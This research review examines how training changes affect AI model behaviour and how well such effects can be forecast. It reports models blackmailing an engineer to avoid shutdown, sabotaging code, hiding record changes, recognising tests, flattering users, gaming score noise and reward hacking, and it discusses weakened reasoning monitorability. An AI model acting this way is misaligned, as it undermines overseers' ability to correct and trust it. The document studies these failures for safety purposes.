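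OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

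An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.70. Changing the weights is enough to reverse which reply the model learns to prefer, even though neither signal is absurd and each reply's scores stay the same.

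Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A bias in those ratings would therefore improve both the reward and the trial's result. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

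OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the effect came from that reward, from the other changes or from their interaction.

### Training that fixes the test

A change can also do much less than its designers intended. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

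The researchers first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in the test and trained the model on replies in which it did the right thing. They also tried a dataset that was nothing like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
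| Similar scenarios, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. More importantly, the model trained on it did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehavior on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it removes the test failures that warn of misbehavior without removing much of the misbehavior itself.

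Nobody could have predicted this from a description of the advice data. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate rose to 19 percent, almost as high as with no such training, even though the data had the same kind of dilemmas and the same format.

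Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the scenarios let the model act through software tools. The model behaved even worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, as if some of its training applied only to a character with that name. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety training. The model never needed the tools during this training, but its behavior in the three scenarios improved faster.

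Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on data resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests also came partly from recognizing that it was being tested, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025). Progress on the original blackmail scenarios didn't rule out other failures either. In later simulated deployments, researchers writing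 on Anthropic's alignment blog saw frontier models alter records and hide changes to code.

In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team sees a great deal of unpublished evidence, but this is a summary rather than an experiment that outsiders can evaluate, and it allows for exceptions.

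Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report one exception in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in trials that each took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which may have filtered out fixes that suited only one test. But the targeted failures already have good benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that are hard to measure.

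### Better prediction, less visible reasoning

All these cases involve changes to the data or the reward late in training. Researchers have done much less work on the side effects of changing the architecture, the optimizer or pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is partly because each comparison may require training a new model from scratch. At least one side effect of pretraining matters for safety.

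Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, often with another AI model, to catch bad intentions or cheating. This works only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities threaten this kind of monitoring.

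Wang, Low and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also strengthened unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

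Here, making the model better at predicting the next token also made its reasoning less visible, which nobody intended. A model that predicts better must do more of the necessary work before it writes each token, so the improvement and the side effect may be difficult to separate.

In a looped transformer, each token passes through the same layers several times, which lets the model do more computation before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of looping.

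Unwritten reasoning may now be improving much faster than before, if it keeps tracking perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same private code. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year from 2022 until early 2026 (0.022 in log perplexity), and has since fallen at a rate of about 14 percent a year (0.156 in log perplexity). The faster trend covers less than a year.

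### Models with the same loss

If every side effect tracked the loss, engineers could infer each one from the loss alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), comes close to this idea by proposing perplexity as a shared measure that AI developers could use to compare models and set safety standards. The proposal depends on how similar two models are when their losses match.

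Models with the same loss can behave very similarly if little else differs between them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models of several sizes trained on various amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, even when one was small and trained for longer and another was larger and trained for less time. But all the models used the same text corpus, tokenization and architecture, which many behavior-altering changes replace.

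In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. They used small models and simplified data, so they could tell when the loss had practically reached its lowest possible value. Models that continued to train beyond that point became better at later tasks. Changing the training algorithm could also produce models with equal loss but different performance. This is some of the clearest evidence that an optimizer can have effects that don't appear in the loss curve, but it concerns performance on simple tasks, not honesty or refusals.

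Later training widens the gap. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compared open models that reason before answering, using a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). So if the best open models gained ten points, models with unchanged perplexity would gain about five. Most of that gain presumably comes from better post-training methods, which perplexity isn't meant to measure. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for closed models.

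### From laboratory fine-tuning to production

Laboratory experiments often train a model on only one narrow dataset, whereas a company mixes many kinds of data and then adds safety training. The mixed data and safety training could dilute a side effect or merely restrict it to situations that the safety training doesn't cover.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* summarizes an Anthropic study that is the closest test of emergent misalignment under production conditions. The researchers continued pretraining a model on a mixture in which 1 percent of the documents described ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these tricks. Once the model learned to cheat, misbehavior increased on every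 evaluation, including lying about its goals and cooperating with malicious users. The model also tried to sabotage the researchers' code.

When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior mostly disappeared. The same pattern appeared with insecure code for educational use. Seeing it in two different kinds of training makes it much harder to dismiss as a quirk of small datasets. But the researchers selected vulnerable environments and taught the model the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how often training causes this misbehavior by accident.

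Subliminal learning mainly requires that the model writing the training data and the model trained on it share a starting point. This may be more common in production than an outsider would guess, because companies train models on text from their own earlier models. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice data that it had written. There is no sign that it picked up an unwanted trait, and the results of Nief and colleagues suggest that whether traits transfer depends on details of the training. Still, filtering such data for bad content wouldn't be enough to rule out a transfer.

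The evidence that effects carry over to later training and other models is strongest for beneficial effects. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the gains from training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, though Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods' effects change as models grow.

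In these cases, the targeted measurement usually moved in the intended direction. The code became insecure, users liked the updated GPT-4o, and blackmail fell. The model's behavior was less predictable under a different prompt, in a different format or on a subject that nobody had tested. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing what can go wrong and where to look. Their rates don't carry over to other settings, since changing the prompt alone moved one rate from 97.9 to 0.9 percent.

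Some production changes that look dangerous have no visible side effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and hides what the model is doing. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would do damage.

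## What can be predicted before the full training run?

Teams have to decide on most behavior-altering changes before the full run, because they can't afford to train a large model for every idea. They can train small models first, analyze the new data, or ask experienced researchers. Each method helps predict the result but is wrong fairly often.

### Small runs and fitted curves

A proxy run is a small training run that a team uses to predict the result of a large one. The simplest method is to train one small model on each of two datasets and assume that the dataset that produces the better small model will also produce the better full-size model.

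The other method is to train models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. A common form of such a scaling law is

L(C) = A / C^α + E

where C is the compute spent on training, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how quickly the rest disappears. If E is 2, A is 1 and α is 0.5, a run with one unit of compute has a loss of 3.0, a run with four units has 2.5, and the curve predicts 2.1 for a run with 100 units.

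In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested both methods by training 1,050 models across 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether results from small models predicted which dataset gave the largest models a higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets about 80 percent of the time, and each run took about 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. That leaves about 60 wrong choices out of 300, but many of these may matter little, since the count treats a mistake between two nearly equal datasets like any other. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because even the largest models' scores on a single test varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

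Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws. For the same compute, none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one small model size. This is a little surprising, because only a fitted curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes. The table shows such a case with invented numbers.

| Compute C | Loss with dataset A, 2 + 1/√C | Loss with dataset B, 1.9 + 1.2/√C |
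|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.02 |

A looks better in a single small run, but B wins at full size. A perfect fit to the small runs would predict B's win. But if the fit put B's limit at 1.99 instead of 1.9, it would predict 2.11 for B's large run, and A would appear to win. Magnusson and colleagues often saw curves cross but found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

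*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a case in which the better training choice changed with model size. When good text is scarce, a team may train a model on it many times. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24. With 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did, presumably because a larger model memorizes repeated text sooner. Measuring the small model more precisely would not have helped predict this reversal, because runs at one size don't show how the gap between the two options changes with size.

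Rankings of fine-tuning data can also change with model size. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the two best of seven recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model were also the two best at 7 billion, in reverse order. But the third-best fell to fifth, behind two recipes that had scored clearly lower on the smaller model.

### A small change in the learning rate

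Even at one model size, which dataset performs better can depend on a training setting such as the learning rate. Researchers usually train all their proxy models with identical settings to make the comparison fair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a popular collection of web text with a version with more duplicates removed. The original did better in both loss and benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but the other version did better at a slightly higher one.

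They explain this with a single step of gradient descent. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

−ηa + η²c/2

Here a is the dot product of the training gradient and the gradient for the held-out text, so it measures how well the two agree. The number c measures how sharply the loss curves upward in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and c = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07.

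The training team will later tune the learning rate for whichever dataset it receives, so datasets should be compared at their own tuned rates rather than at one arbitrary rate. Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a tiny learning rate, at which the first term dominates. With this change, the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter proxies and tuned 1-billion-parameter models rose above 0.95 across 23 data recipes (1 means the same order). They also prove that the method works for very wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network.

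This is a large improvement for a simple fix, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it mainly predicts loss. A model whose weights have barely changed from their starting values also can't show a behavior that appears only late in training.

### From loss to behavior

A model's loss is easier to forecast than its ability to do a task. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row, the model gets each right with probability p, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the loss per token falls from 0.36 to 0.11, but the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 35 percent. In small models, the share may be so close to zero that two training datasets appear equally good.

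Magnusson and colleagues found that measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, raised the share of correct choices between datasets from little better than guessing to about 80 percent on two programming tests. It made no such difference on two mathematics tests. Predictability also varied widely between tasks. Tiny runs were enough for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, beat guessing only when they came from partly trained models of the full target size.

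*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary loss is a weak guide for comparing different kinds of models. When the researchers ranked 18 reasoning models by loss on web text, the rank correlation with scores on hard reasoning tests was only 0.36. They then had each model read expert solutions and recorded measures for every token, such as how highly the model had ranked the expert's next token. A combination of 80 such measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests the researchers had not used to build it. On the DataDecide models, measures of this kind ranked the datasets as well as direct testing did, with about 10,000 times less compute.

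This method needs example solutions, so it covers only abilities that somebody has thought of and can demonstrate. Patel and colleagues also cite a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

A smooth loss curve is almost no evidence that a change preserves rare behaviors. If one token in a million belongs to a reply to a harmful request, and a change raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 5, the average loss rises by 0.000004, which is too small to detect in the loss of any proxy run.

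### Predicting behavior from preference data

Another approach starts from the data that will cause the change. Late in training, many teams use preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. A common method called DPO (direct preference optimization) raises the probability of the preferred replies relative to the rejected ones. In theory, the ideal result of training on a reward r is

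new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β limits how far the model may move. If one reply's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds of that reply against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The reward doesn't record why people preferred a reply. If preferred replies are more accurate and also contain more links, training rewards both.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to work out these lessons in advance. Their company, Goodfire, calls the method predictive data debugging. They applied it to Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. The main version works as follows:

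1. **Find the concepts in each reply.** The researchers run the model over both replies in every pair, before any preference training. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as refusing a request.
2. **Group similar items.** They group features that tend to occur together, and pairs whose replies are about similar things.
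3. **Compare preferred and rejected replies.** For each group of pairs, they calculate how much more often a group of features occurs in the preferred replies. They subtract the figure for the rest of the dataset, because preferred replies may be longer and contain more of everything.
4. **Check the result on two halves.** They keep a difference only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank the rest by size.

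Suppose 1,000 pairs contain harmful requests written as stories, and refusal appears in 100 of the preferred replies and 600 of the rejected ones. The score is (100 − 600)/1,000 = −0.5. If the score for the other pairs is +0.1, the difference is −0.6, and the method predicts that training will make the model refuse harmful requests written as stories less often.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci. The predicted changes in features matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. A second version of the method, which groups pairs by what the prompt asks, reached only 0.58. Each group often makes up about 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

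An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the researchers measured the actual changes with the same features, on prompts from the same dataset. It shows that the model's replies moved in the predicted directions on familiar prompts, but a team can't use it to predict how often the model will misbehave on unfamiliar ones.

### The Olmo regression and the dead fish

The method flagged many pairs in which the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Bhalla and colleagues then tested four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference training had improved general ability in all four but had also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

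The researchers could trace this regression to individual examples because the data are public. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one example whose prompt is set in a fictional world without ethics, where the model plays a rogue AI that must find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The preferred reply goes along with the role-play. Ai2 (2026) reports that such examples explain part of the regression.

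Knowing the cause made repairs possible. The most consistent repair, reward shaping, replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a reply shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Models trained this way generally refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and they kept much of the improvement in general ability.

Engineers already had tests for harmful compliance, so they could have found that regression by training the model and running those tests. The method also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. One group of prompts consisted of requests for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, which kills the nearby fish. Replies that included the scene were preferred over refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

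General tests of sycophancy showed almost no change after training, but the model had begun to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. Another group of training examples taught the model to give more links on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented.

The researchers had less success preventing these narrow changes. They tried to suppress four, and the improvement was statistically clear only for the invented links. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not fully stop that behavior from growing. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from an earlier training stage, so preference training may have strengthened something the model had already learned. A prediction based on one dataset can therefore be wrong because of data the model was trained on earlier.

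The researchers also planted a fault to see whether they could remove it. They rewrote replies to 5 percent of the prompts so that the preferred reply mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its replies. Several repairs greatly reduced that share. The planted fault is a useful check, but it was unusually large and the researchers knew what to look for. Nobody knows how many other changes the method missed, and it can't find a behavior that none of its features represents.

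### Tracing a behavior to its examples

Data attribution means finding the training examples responsible for a behavior. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain and measure the difference, but doing this for every example in Dolci would take about 260,000 training runs. Researchers therefore use approximations, one of which compares gradients, as in the formula for a single step. If an example's gradient aligns with the gradient for the behavior, training on that example strengthens the behavior. This method requires a gradient for every example and doesn't account for how the effect changes over many steps.

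Another method takes less compute and scores each preference pair using the model's internal activity. Researchers average this activity over replies that show a behavior, then subtract the average over replies that don't, to get a vector d. For each pair, they subtract the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the preferred reply. The score is the dot product of d with that difference. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A high score predicts that training on the pair will strengthen the behavior.

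Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a test with Olmo 2 7B, an earlier model that had also become more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, and used it to flag training pairs. Removing the flagged pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78 percent, which suggests that many of the labels were backwards. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data and saw the behavior change.

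A separate team, Sun, Conmy and Engels, found a similar decline in safety in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*). Safety-related values grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. The team predicted the changes in values from activation directions and the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

The weakness of using a chosen direction is that somebody has to know which one to choose. *Where do LLM values come from* notes the same limit in another method, which can predict an unintended behavior only if the user knows what kind of behavior to test for. Goodfire's features avoid this problem, but they produce a long list that people have to read.

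*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also provides evidence against relying on filters. The study scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples with four families of methods, including probes, an AI judge and variants of Goodfire's approach. It removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random. Filtering worked poorly. One possible reason is that many examples each contribute a little to the behavior, as when a model picks up a trait from lists of numbers. Another is that the behavior was already in the model and almost any fine-tuning would have brought it out.

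These results don't necessarily contradict Goodfire's. In a preference pair, the rejected reply shows what the model should move away from, so a bad pair is relatively easy to identify. Ordinary fine-tuning examples have only one reply, so they lack this contrast. I would trust a filter more for preference data than for other data, but in either case only after retraining to check it.

### Trying the change on a small model

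A team can also apply the change to a small model and measure the behavior directly. Chen and colleagues did this in the study of automated researchers mentioned in the last section. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods for ten failures in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents tried around 1,600 methods.

Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would therefore score 0, even if it closed 90 percent of the gap on the others. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

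These figures are probably too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods with no real benefit had normally distributed errors, the best would typically look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues classified 39 submissions as cheating, mostly for this reason.

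On the held-out benchmarks, which are better evidence, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. The success on models up to 4.7 times as large is reassuring, but a frontier model may be hundreds of times as large as a model with 2 billion parameters.

In one trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet had optimized its data for this audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well the data worked.

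Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They checked for damage only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. In a 30-minute trial, an agent also can't reduce a failure that has no benchmark or one that appears only after days of work. The researchers suggest training a model to forecast new failures from a description of the training setup, but so far this is only a proposal.

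### Asking experts

Judgment takes less compute than any other evidence because it requires no training runs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs.

Experienced researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched others' 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68 percent among judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that experts agree with the labels on these unusually clear cases 77 percent of the time.

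The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 percent of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models were closer to chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at maximum effort, but none of the four other models tested at different effort levels improved in both formats the researchers tried.

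A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. More basically, nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record which ones researchers preferred, not which ones succeeded. The benchmark also covers research proposals in general, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting the effects of a training change. Still, it suggests that a team shouldn't adopt a change just because an AI model, or one confident expert, likes the idea.

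### Why a forecast is not a proof

An equivalence proof shows that a particular change preserves behavior for every input the proof covers. Kernels proved equivalent to the originals are still equivalent when they run together. DataDecide's 80 percent accuracy is an average over many choices, and it doesn't show which choices are wrong. If a team makes five independent choices, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, it has only a 33 percent chance of getting all five right.

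More experiments can reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they still cover only the behavior that the team chose to measure. A thousand more proxy runs scored on multiple-choice tests would never have revealed the fan fiction about dead fish. The experiments also differ from the full run in size, length and earlier training. Unlike a proof by induction over training steps, a forecast therefore has to assume that the pattern continues, and the team can check that only by training the large model.

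## What should each kind of change have to show before adoption?

A training team can approve changes too easily or too slowly. A fault can affect every model the team trains until somebody finds it, and users may notice it first, as they did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But a team that rejects a correct speedup uses more GPU time on every later run. AI agents make the choice harder because they propose changes faster than people can examine them. In one recent experiment, four agents ran 500 jobs in 104 hours, or about one every 12 minutes.

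### Faster steps or fewer steps

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, describe a system from ByteDance and several universities in which an AI agent may make both kinds of change. The agent tries to reach a fixed loss in as little time as possible. The training time is

T = N × t

where N is the number of steps and t is the average time per step. A systems-only search keeps the learning algorithm, and therefore N, and tries to reduce t. A joint search may also change the algorithm, and tries to reduce the product.

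Suppose the reference takes 1,000 steps of 2 seconds each, or 2,000 seconds. A systems-only search that halves the time per step reduces this to 1,000 seconds. A joint search might find an algorithm that needs only 600 steps of 1.2 seconds each, or 720 seconds. The best possible result of a joint search is never slower than that of a systems-only search, because a joint search can also keep the algorithm unchanged.

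Joint changes, however, are much harder to check. After a systems-only change, an engineer can time a few steps, multiply by N, and compare the updates with those of the reference. Neither shortcut works once the algorithm changes. Chen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may differ from the reference at the first update and still reach the target sooner, or match it for many updates and then miss the target. It may also need fewer steps on one dataset and more on another. Confirming the speedup may therefore take a full run.

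In A-Train, the agent has about 20 hours to edit the training code. A separate evaluator sets the learning rate, its schedule and the number of steps, because agents otherwise spent much of their time tuning these for easy gains. The evaluator verifies that the agent hasn't changed the measuring code, and a language model checks each edit for violations such as shortened training texts. The evaluator also trains a model with the edited code on data the agent can't see.

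To be accepted, an edit must be faster than the latest accepted version, but its loss must be close to that of the original reference, so that small increases can't add up over many edits. For each of n test examples, let d be the amount by which the new version's loss exceeds the reference's. The evaluator calculates

U = ( Σd + c √n sd(d) ) / W

where W is the number of scored tokens, sd is the standard deviation, and c is a statistical constant, about 1.66 for 100 examples. U is a cautious estimate of the extra loss per token, and it must not exceed the tolerance. With 100 examples of 50 tokens each, an average d of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, U is (10 + 16.6)/5,000, or about 0.005, although the measured excess is only 0.002. Noise therefore counts against a change. In a test that looks for a statistically significant difference, noise helps a bad change pass.

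After the search, the researchers froze the code and tested it on new data against a reference that they had tuned separately.

| Model and hardware | Speedup on the main test | Examples of behavior-altering changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, datacenter GPU | 14.10 times | Additional loss on users' prompts, 8-bit weight gradients |
| Qwen3-1.7B, consumer GPU | 11.60 times | 4-bit gradients, 16-bit optimizer averages |
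| Granite-4.0-H-1B, datacenter GPU | 7.64 times | No training of the lowest 4 of 40 layers |
| Whisper-base (speech), CPU | 3.77 times | No training of the part that processes sound |

In the first setting, training took 229 seconds instead of 3,224. All four versions met their loss targets. These were short fine-tuning runs on small models, so the evaluator could repeat them. Checking the agent's edits in the first setting took 23 GPU-hours, and the faster code would save that much compute after 28 runs like the one in the main test. A company that trains a very large model once has no such series of runs to make up for the compute used in full-size tests.

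### How much each kind contributes

The researchers also ran systems-only searches in the two Qwen settings. On the datacenter GPU, the joint search's code was 1.05 to 1.59 times as fast as the systems-only code, depending on the data. On the test where the joint search's code was 14.10 times as fast as the reference, the systems-only code was therefore at least 8.9 times as fast, so systems changes must have accounted for most of the speedup. On the consumer GPU, the joint search's code was 3.09 to 5.59 times as fast as the systems-only code, which was itself only 2.1 to 3.8 times as fast as the reference on the main test. Much of the joint search's advantage there came from 4- or 8-bit number formats, which this GPU processes quickly. How much each kind of change contributes thus depends heavily on the hardware, even for the same model.

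METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

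Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labor includes work by AI. Doubling the labor alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both multiplies it by 2. Neither estimate separates faster kernels from better data or algorithms, so they don't show how much of a company's progress a policy for one kind of change would affect.

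AI agents can already find large speedups, and they often improve training by combining known methods, but one test suggests that they are still weak at inventing new learning rules. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

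### What a loss target leaves out

A-Train's target limits only how much worse the model may become at predicting the test text. In the first setting, the agent trained the model to predict users' prompts as well as the replies. Each step took longer, but the model reached the target in fewer steps. The resulting model may behave differently in ways that its loss doesn't show. The insecure-code experiments showed that a model can learn its fine-tuning task and also become hostile on unrelated subjects.

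The target can even miss a serious bug. In another A-Train search, the agent swapped the order of two attention calls and discovered that the version the evaluator had already accepted computed badly corrupted gradients. The agent traced the problem to a caching bug in cuDNN and fixed it.

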